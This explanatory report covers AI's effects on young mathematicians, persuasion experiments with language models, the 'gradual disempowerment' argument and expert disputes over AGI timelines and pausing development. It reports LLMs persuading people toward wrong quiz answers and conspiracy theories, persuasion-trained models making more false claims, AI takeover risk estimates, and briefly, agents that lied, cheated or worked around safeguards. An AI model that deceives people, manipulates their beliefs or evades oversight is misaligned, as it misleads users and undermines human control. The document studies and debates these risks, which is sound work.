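| Question | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of staying in academic mathematics | About 70% lower | 9% higher |
| Motivation to do research | 77% less | 10% more |
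| Getting a permanent university post | 76% harder | 7% easier |
| Using AI for research | 55% dislike it | 31% like it |

If AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 respondents would be "very unhappy" and six "very happy".

The survey's exact percentages are uncertain because of how it spread. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the three researchers had planned a small questionnaire for a letter to their own department about the problems AI was causing, but it spread to nearly 60 universities. Respondents chose whether to take part, and people who were worried about AI probably had more reason to answer. The true share with falling hopes could be well below 70%, but only a very skewed sample could reverse a result of 70% to 9%.

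Almost everyone answered before October 6, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Opinions may have become gloomier since then, or recovered as people found new work to do. Respondents also reported only how their chances of staying had changed, so someone whose chance fell from 90% to 80% counts the same as someone who has decided to leave. Romero adds that people may not act on their answers.

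Many people who dislike AI use it anyway. DeepTech reports that more than 60% of respondents who use AI for research pay for it themselves, and about 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month on the most expensive ChatGPT subscription. The article attributes this mainly to fear of falling behind in the competition to publish.

A different way of judging mathematicians might relieve some of that pressure. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, want departments to stop treating papers as decisive evidence of ability and to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations. They expect mathematicians to spend more time interpreting and explaining what AI finds. That work requires deep mathematical knowledge, which takes years to acquire. If many students leave now, fewer people in ten years will be able to tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended.

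### Experiments on persuasion

A stronger system could also change what people believe and so influence the decisions they still make. Researchers have tested this by having AI and people argue for the same positions.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, education and political party. With those facts, GPT-4 was more persuasive than human opponents 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Without them, it had no clear advantage. Human opponents did not benefit from the same facts.

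In a second experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a quiz while a persuader argued for a particular answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus for succeeding.

| Answer the persuader argued for | Quiz takers who chose it, AI persuader | Quiz takers who chose it, human persuader |
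|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Incorrect | 45.7% | 35.4% |

The AI's advantage was larger when it argued for wrong answers. This is partly because quiz takers already knew or guessed many of the correct answers, which left less room for arguments in favor of correct answers to change the result.

Quiz answers are easier to change than political opinions, and a changed answer may not last. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Between 36% and 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, while adapting arguments to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive versions filled their answers with factual claims, and more of those claims were false.

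Truth still seems to matter when AI persuades people. In *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies*, Costello and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. The model was about as good at making them believe the theory as at making them doubt it. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting the theories. A later conversation that corrected the false claims undid the new beliefs.

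None of these experiments tested a system far more persuasive than people. The models were much weaker than those of late 2026, and the human persuaders were mostly ordinary participants, not experienced lawyers, negotiators or con artists. Most participants had only one conversation, with a stranger. An AI assistant that someone has trusted for two years, and that knows their finances and friendships, might have much more influence, or the person might have learned when to ignore it.

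Extrapolating from current models doesn't establish how persuasive future systems will be. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in a model's scale added only about 1.6 percentage points to the change in opinion. If that trend continued, a thousandfold increase would add about 5 points, which could decide a close election but would not let a system persuade anyone of anything. However, persuasion training had a larger effect than scale, and nobody knows what better training could achieve. Readers may also limit how persuasive a system can be, however good its arguments, because they can stop reading.

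### How competition could take decisions away from people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control of decisions without anyone persuading them to give it up. The argument does not assume that AI systems are hostile or that one of them suddenly seizes power.

Suppose two companies each choose between keeping people in charge and deferring to AI. The invented figures below show what each outcome is worth to a company's owners, counting both profit and the control they want to keep.

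| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival defers to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps people in charge | 10 | 5 |
| Company defers to AI | 13 | 8 |

The company gains by deferring whatever its rival does. It gets 13 instead of 10 if the rival keeps people in charge, and 8 instead of 5 if the rival defers. Both companies therefore defer and get 8, although both would prefer the 10 they would get if both kept people in charge. The young mathematicians who pay for AI they dislike may be in a similar position.

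In practice, the change could happen in stages:

1. One company lets an AI system set prices and order stock. The system reacts within seconds, while rivals wait for a manager's approval.
2. The rivals lose customers and adopt similar systems. Their managers still review the decisions, but review is now the slowest step, so each company reviews fewer of them.
3. The managers get out of practice, and the companies stop hiring people who could do the job. Going back would now be slow and expensive.
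4. Suppliers and lenders adopt AI systems that expect an answer within seconds. A company that went back to human decisions would have trouble doing business with them.

Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument from companies to whole societies. Governments and businesses have served people partly because they have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Workers can strike, and a government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the taxes, people would lose much of this bargaining power. They could still vote, but companies could spend their profits lobbying against any law that would restore human control, and officials might depend on AI advice when judging such a law.

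### Objections to the argument

One objection is that delegating a decision is different from losing control of it. Shareholders leave nearly all decisions to managers and can still dismiss them. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, owners could tell the systems to warn them before a change became irreversible. This would help with the third stage, in which companies lose the ability to go back. It would not remove the conflict in the table, because a system faithful to its own company would still advise it to defer.

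Governments can change the payoffs. In the example, a penalty of more than 3 for deferring would make keeping people in charge the better choice, whatever the rival did. Societies already restrict competition this way, for example by limiting truck drivers' hours. But a national law does not bind foreign companies, and governments also compete with each other, most dangerously in war.

Markets may also punish companies that give up control too early. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about self-driving cars, where Waymo's caution served it better than haste served some of its rivals. The argument works well for car crashes, which are sudden and public, but it is less reassuring about a slow loss of influence, which might never produce an event that leads customers to punish a company.

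People are also less willing to defer to AI than one might expect from the argument. The doctors who diagnosed bleeding in the gut, for example, often kept a wrong answer after seeing the AI's correct one. But those doctors had no competitor who would take their patients if they were slower or less accurate.

The logic of the table is sound, so the argument depends mainly on whether real payoffs resemble the ones in it. They probably do in stock trading, where a delay of a second can cost money, but they may not in a primary school, where parents might pay more for human teachers. Nobody has measured the payoffs across an economy, so the danger is plausible, but we can't tell from this argument how likely it is.

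### The dispute of November 2026

Leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should deliberately hand over decisions. On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will give authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that it makes sense for people to drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

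Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He also argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first, which is the same competitive reasoning as in the table. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

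Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that it was extremely common for people who work on AI safety to expect a handover, though not all of them welcome it.

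Amodei replied the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he distinguished governing, which he does not want AI to do, from tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where more freedom for AI would often save lives. He thought it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI to protect jobs or to limit how far AI can develop stronger AI by itself.

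Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

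All three men therefore say that people should govern. Amodei's earlier remarks are mostly compatible with his reply, since they mainly concern particular kinds of decision, but his distinction between tasks and governing is hard to apply to cases that fall between the two. Deciding whether one applicant qualifies for a disability benefit looks like a task, but a system that decides every application in a country, and whose reasoning officials cannot follow, has a large part in governing it. In their statements, Wang and Altman don't specify which of these decisions people should keep either. Gradual disempowerment could also happen even if every company opposed a handover, because each step would look like the automation of one more task.

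The companies have commercial reasons for what they say. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and Mills reports that some AI leaders privately fear talk of handing over decisions will add to a political backlash.

### What the expert panel expects

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public how AI would affect people in the United States over the next 20 years.

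| Answer | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will make people better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
| AI's overall effect will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

Of the experts, 58.3% expected people to get better at making difficult decisions, compared with 36.9% of the public. Another 39% of the public expected people to get worse.

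Some of this disagreement may come from the meaning of "better". The Turkish students solved more problems with a chatbot and fewer after they lost it, so optimists and pessimists could both be right if only the optimists are imagining people who still have AI. Relationships are different, because a chatbot can't form a friendship for two people. Experts were more optimistic than the public about problem-solving and decisions, but about two thirds of both groups expected AI to make people worse at forming relationships.

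## What experts expect and why they disagree

In late 2026, some informed people expect AI to surpass humans at nearly all intellectual work within two years, while others expect it around the middle of the century. Part of the gap exists because they are answering different questions, and the rest because they disagree about a few premises that nobody can yet test.

### The case for 2027 or 2028

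The argument for early dates was made as early as 1965 by the mathematician Irving John Good, whom Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

The AI Futures Project expects this process to begin soon, with a superhuman AI researcher likely arriving in 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the project's Daniel Kokotajlo says full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027, though it could take until 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress would then probably accelerate a great deal. Current weaknesses, such as the need for enormous amounts of data, would disappear fairly quickly because the automated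 researchers would work on them too. He thinks there is an over 50% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029.

A chart in Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) shows that the group's dates for AI beating top human experts drifted later during 2025, then moved sharply earlier. Each author's date now falls between September 2027 and September 2028. An earlier revision, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), shows how much such dates depend on a few judgments. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought an 80% time horizon of one year would be enough, rather than three. Reaching the lower threshold takes about 1.6 fewer doublings. At his new estimate of four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

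Other people revised their forecasts after METR's assessment of Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. According to Way Into AI, he called this "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

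Mowshowitz also thinks many of these people should have revised their forecasts months earlier. He asks what they had expected a METR report from inside Anthropic to show. The criticism is sound probabilistic reasoning, since someone who can foresee that they will shorten their forecast after the next report should shorten it now.

80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports that many experts had longer timelines in late 2025 than a year before. In October 2025, the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", but two months later he called them "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession".

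Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is more cautious, giving just under a 30% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. It also predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will complete half of certain software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, provided that the results are easy to check and the tasks need few new ideas. A forecaster can therefore expect extreme progress on some kinds of programming and still think that AI research will probably not be fully automated two years later.

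### The case for a slower path

Ege Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI is improving quickly. By the end of 2027, he expects systems that can beat any video game sold on Steam and control a robot well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. But his median date for full automation is 2040, and he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%.

Erdil's main doubt is about what he calls a software-only singularity, in which AI researchers have a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, but use both so much better that ten years of progress happen in perhaps six months. The feedback would have to continue through many factors of ten before it faded. He thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence in this. The forecasts for 2027 and 2028 don't strictly require a case this extreme, but they are much less likely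 without some version of it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University object to the idea that AI will arrive on a particular date. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call AI a "normal technology", a category in which they include electricity and the internet. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They expect very large effects that come gradually, as people and institutions learn to use each new ability.

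In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (July 2026) considers the framework correct unless and until some discontinuity occurs, such as one caused by AI improving itself. He takes that possibility seriously, but argues that no milestone inside a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

Narayanan gave his reasons in a later comment on Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI now leads. He says observers tend to confuse several things: delegating a task, automating it, automating a whole process, making faster progress, and starting an intelligence explosion. His precedent is software companies, where many teams now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. It is also unclear how much their users have gained.

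He expects research to go the same way. Once people understand a piece of work well enough to specify it, they can hand it to AI. They keep the essential work between tasks, which is hard to specify and limits the overall speed. He also worries that researchers who use similar models will come to have similar ideas. In his own tests, AI agents lacked creativity and judgment, but he sets those results aside because better models might soon overcome the weakness. His argument is stronger for not relying on AI staying bad at anything in particular, though it still assumes there will always be work that nobody can specify and AI cannot learn by watching.

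Other researchers doubt that current methods can reach human-level ability. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that a system trained mainly to predict text will not gain a working model of the physical world or learn to plan in it. The best evidence for this view is that models need far more data than people do and still do much worse on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The 2026 results in mathematics count against any claim that such systems cannot reason, but they provide little evidence about whether the systems can learn on the job or handle physical objects.

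The survey question also leaves out new methods, which developers work on alongside scaling. Reasoning training was one that few people had expected. Someone can agree with the 76% and still expect AGI soon if they think researchers or AI systems will find the missing methods.

The expert panel's forecasts are later than Erdil's. In April and May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. But on average the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would matter about as much as electricity, and another 35% that it would matter at least as much as agriculture. Only the first of these outcomes is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by a normal technology.

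### How the wording changes the answer

These forecasts concern different events and carry different conditions.

| Source of the forecast | Event | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely in 2027 |
| Redwood Research | Full automation of AI research | None stated | Just under 30% by the end of 2028 |
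| Erdil | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | None stated | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | None stated | Median 2040 |
| Panel experts | More than half the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Panel superforecasters | More than half the panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | Median 2047 |

The panel counts a system as AGI only if it is on sale, costs no more than five times as much as human labor, and beats a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that a company used only internally would not count, however capable it was. Panelists forecast when most of their fellow panelists will agree that such a system exists, rather than when it will first exist. A panelist who expected AGI in 2032 but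 thought that colleagues would argue about it until 2036 should answer 2036.

The condition also makes the median look earlier than it is. An 80% chance of AGI before 2100, combined with a 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, gives a 40% chance by 2050. The experts' 75th percentile was 2065, which gives a 60% chance by that year. The chance therefore reaches 50% around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines the medians of separate answers.

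Wording had a much larger effect in the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The median of 2047 was for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median of 2116 was for machines that could do every occupation. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close together. Sarma and colleagues attribute the difference to economic deployment, which they think the later milestone also requires. But Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider only whether automation would be feasible and to ignore adoption. (Language models drafted the text by Sarma and colleagues, and people then checked and revised it.)

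A more likely explanation is that people imagine different things. They may picture a list of test questions when they read "every task", and surgeons, nannies and priests when they read "every occupation". Sarma and colleagues report that even with one definition, changes in framing can move the median by 10 to 15 years, such as asking for the chance by a certain year instead of the year by which the chance reaches 50%. Answers that move by 69 years when a word changes cannot reflect a settled view. The survey is better evidence that researchers' predicted dates are getting earlier, since the median moved 13 years earlier for tasks and 48 years earlier for occupations between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

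Readers can also mistake the most likely year for the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their medians were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027 and the median is 2030, but the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027 is only 20%. Someone who read the scenario as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027 would have been much more confident in that date than Kokotajlo and colleagues were.

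Mowshowitz lists other events that people may mean when they discuss timelines, including the moment when people are no longer involved in AI research, the last moment when human decisions can change the outcome, and the moment when AI is visibly in charge. Human decisions could stop affecting the outcome years before anyone noticed.

### Where the positions part

Better definitions would not remove the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organizations often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

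Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree less than their dates suggest. Patel had planned a debate between them and was surprised by how much they agreed on, including that their probabilities do not differ hugely. A forecast like theirs depends on several steps all happening, so moderate differences over each step multiply into a larger difference over the outcome. Suppose that AI must first automate AI research by a certain date, progress must then accelerate sharply, and the resulting skill must carry over to other fields. A forecaster who gives each step an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, gets 51% for all three. One who gives them 60%, 60% and 55% gets 20%. These step probabilities are invented, but the results are close to the chances that Kokotajlo and Erdil give.

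The two men disagree most about the middle step, which depends on how much researchers can achieve without more chips. METR's evidence from Anthropic does not settle this, because Anthropic may have expanded its experiments too.

The last step, from research to other fields, depends partly on data. Kokotajlo expects faster research to produce systems that learn from experience as flexibly as people do. Such systems would not need separately collected data for medicine, law and management, which would greatly weaken the objection from LeCun and others. Without them, AI could transform programming and mathematics years before it could run a hospital. Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of AI debate, considers this the largest uncertainty in his forecast. In an interview with Reed in June 2026, he said that people put too much weight on the difference between tasks with checkable answers and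 tasks that need judgment. He expects superintelligence in about two to three years but accepts that it could take ten to 20.

The AI Futures Project leaves deliberate slowdowns out of its forecast while urging companies and governments to bring one about. Including them can change the result. If a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that prevents it, the overall chance is 45%, so its arrival that year goes from likely to unlikely with no change in the technical forecast. The group's prediction could also fail because people believed it and slowed down, and that failure would not show that its model was wrong.

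### Economists, and what happens after AI succeeds

People can also disagree about the consequences of the same AI, as *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI professionals from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants took about eight hours on average. They estimated the probability of each of three scenarios for AI in 2030, then forecast the American economy both overall and under each scenario.

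Economists gave an average probability of 38.6% to the slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. They gave 47.4% to the moderate scenario, in which AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days, and 14.0% to the rapid one, in which it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

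The surprising result is what economists expect if AI progress is rapid.

| Group | Yearly growth in 2045–2049, all scenarios considered | Yearly growth in 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| AI professionals | 3.0% | 5.3% |

An economy that grows 3.5% a year doubles in about 20 years, and one that grows 5.3% a year doubles in about 13. The United States grew at comparable rates after the Second World War. In the rapid scenario, the economists also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. That would be a large change, but they did not expect anything like the explosive growth that some theories predict.

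Karger and colleagues then measured how much of the disagreement came from the probabilities people gave the scenarios and how much from what they expected within each one. The middle half of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability between 7% and 20%. In a simplified example where growth is 3.5% in the rapid scenario and 2.5% otherwise, two economists at the ends of that range differ by only 0.13 percentage points in the overall growth they expect. If both instead gave the rapid scenario 14%, but one expected 2.5% growth in it and the other 6%, they would differ by 0.49 points, almost four times as much.

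In the real data, too, disagreement about long-run economic outcomes came mainly from different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less from beliefs about how fast AI would improve. Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025. Forecasts also varied more within each group than between groups, so knowing that someone is an economist is of fairly little help in predicting their forecast.

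This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on adoption, but only for economic outcomes. The study did not break down disagreement about when superintelligence will arrive or whether it is dangerous. Some economists may also not have taken the rapid scenario literally. Machines that surpass people at most mental and physical work could presumably do most economic research and build most factories, so 3.5% growth seems oddly low for such a world. Economists have reasons for caution, since regulation, construction and habit have slowed earlier technologies. But growth economists' estimates differ widely. Karger and colleagues cite one estimate that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, and a model of a world with AGI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year.

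The survey's slow scenario for 2030 already looks too slow for programming. AI systems now have about a 50% chance of completing benchmark tasks that take a person about a work week, although these tasks are tidier than freelance jobs.

### Who counts as an expert

No group has all the relevant knowledge. Employees of AI companies see unreleased models, economists know how earlier technologies spread, and superforecasters have good forecasting records on other subjects. In the study by Karger and colleagues, about 3% of the experts they contacted completed the survey, and only two of the 69 economists came from the sample of famous economists. Adjusting for experience and location barely changed the results, but it could not correct for unmeasured differences, such as greater interest in AI among those who spent eight hours on the survey.

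Critics of the early forecasts often point to financial motives. Salvaggio notes that METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic appeared shortly before the company's share sale, which had a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the industry.

The profit motive does not explain everyone's warnings, though a company can profit from a reputation for building something enormously powerful. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, joined scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic in September to warn of an intelligence explosion and urge governments to act. Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI and now wants companies to pause. Erdil works at a leading AI company but forecasts one of the later dates.

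The other camps have interests too. The AI Futures Project is famous for a scenario set in 2027, Irving runs a research organization that exists because of the danger he describes, and Narayanan and Kapoor are turning their framework into a book due in 2027. These interests don't make any of them wrong, but a forecast is more informative when it goes against what its source wants to be true, or when someone with no stake can check the evidence behind it.

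### Responsible scepticism

The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates the early forecasts into three claims about what will happen and how fast: that AI will soon automate AI research and speed up its own progress, that this will quickly produce systems far better than any person at virtually every cognitive task, and that those systems will transform the world soon afterward.

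Williams is broadly sympathetic to what he calls responsible scepticism. A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving rapidly, does not dismiss it as fancy auto-complete, and does not assume that human minds contain something machines could never copy. Williams places Narayanan and the psychologist Steven Pinker in this group. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, so one can reject predictions of catastrophe and still take ordinary dangers seriously. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026), who foresaw the fall in solar and battery prices long before most people, takes a sceptical view of AI self-improvement.

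Williams doubts the early forecasts partly because extraordinary events are rare, and these forecasts predict the largest and fastest change in history within a few years. How likely a person thought the forecasts were to begin with affects what they should conclude from new evidence. Suppose the evidence from 2026 is 20 times as likely if the early forecasts are right as if they are wrong. Someone who had given them a 1% chance should now give them about 17%, and someone who had given them 10% should now give them about 69%. These two people could therefore disagree about what to do even if they agreed about all the evidence.

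Williams knows of no decisive argument for this scepticism, so sceptics have to allow that the early forecasts might be right. He also thinks the best sceptical arguments concern only the speed and scale of the change, not its direction. AI research may become automated more slowly, superintelligence may be uneven, and society may take decades to change. A sceptic who expects the change in 2045 for these reasons should still want schools, laws and safety research to prepare for it.

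His distinction works less well for the last claim. Whether people can steer a transformation depends mostly on its speed, so someone who is right about the direction but wrong about the speed by a factor of ten may recommend the wrong policies.

### Whether to act before the dispute is settled

*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Irving was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and is now chief scientist at the nonprofit Resolution. He chose 50% as a rough estimate because several basic disputes about AI's abilities, its motives and how people will respond are unresolved, and he expects them to stay that way until it is too late to change course. He wants AI development to pause now.

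Irving expects no answer in time because all the evidence comes from systems that remain weaker than people in important ways. He told Reed about Sparrow, a model he worked on at DeepMind around 2022. The team trained it to answer factual questions without saying racist things, then trained it to write poetry. It still avoided racism when answering questions, but readily wrote horrible racist poems. Irving fears that good behavior will similarly fail to carry over when systems pass the human level. Developers can try again if an experiment produces a weak model, but a serious failure to control a superintelligence may be permanent.

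He admits a pause has a downside, since stronger models would do more good. But he thinks people have barely begun to use the existing models, so growth could continue for perhaps ten years without new training. He also thinks fewer than ten people, mostly company heads and political leaders, could substantially slow development if they agreed to.

People can oppose acting on such numbers without being confident that AI is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count, no accepted theory to calculate from, and no forecasters with a scored record on events of this kind. A government that restricted technology because one expert put the probability at 50% would have to explain why it ignored another expert's 1%. Erdil also thinks it is too early to pause. One worry raised in his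 conversation with Kokotajlo is that people would still not understand what is at stake, and a pause without public support might not last.

Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, has more sympathy for this objection than most people who share her fears. She disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about the danger, but she thinks that if governments relaxed their standards of evidence, the likely result would be vaccine bans and other harmful policies rather than careful rules for AI. Scientific caution can cause long delays. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896, about 80 years before scientists broadly agreed. With AI, she believes this caution has a serious chance of getting people killed. Unlike Irving, though, she thinks scientists might agree in time, because new models keep providing evidence, including thousands of public examples of agents that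 lied, cheated or worked around safeguards.

Irving's argument would also apply if the risk were much lower than 50%. If a pause removed a tenth of the risk, it would lower a 50% risk by five percentage points and a 5% risk by half a point, and many people would make large sacrifices for either. But the argument depends on a pause reducing the risk, which is also uncertain. Researchers would have to use the time well, and the companies or countries that kept going would have to be no more dangerous than those that stopped.

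Sarma and colleagues propose that governments could prepare for early AGI without agreeing on how likely it is. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, because it is plausible and would be very serious. Governments could also decide in advance which events would make them reconsider. Sarma and colleagues suggest two, which are AI completing software projects of several weeks alone and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. By late 2026, AI had come part of the way to both, with a time horizon of about a work week and with Claude leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research. A government that starts planning only after both events may have little time to carry out its plan.
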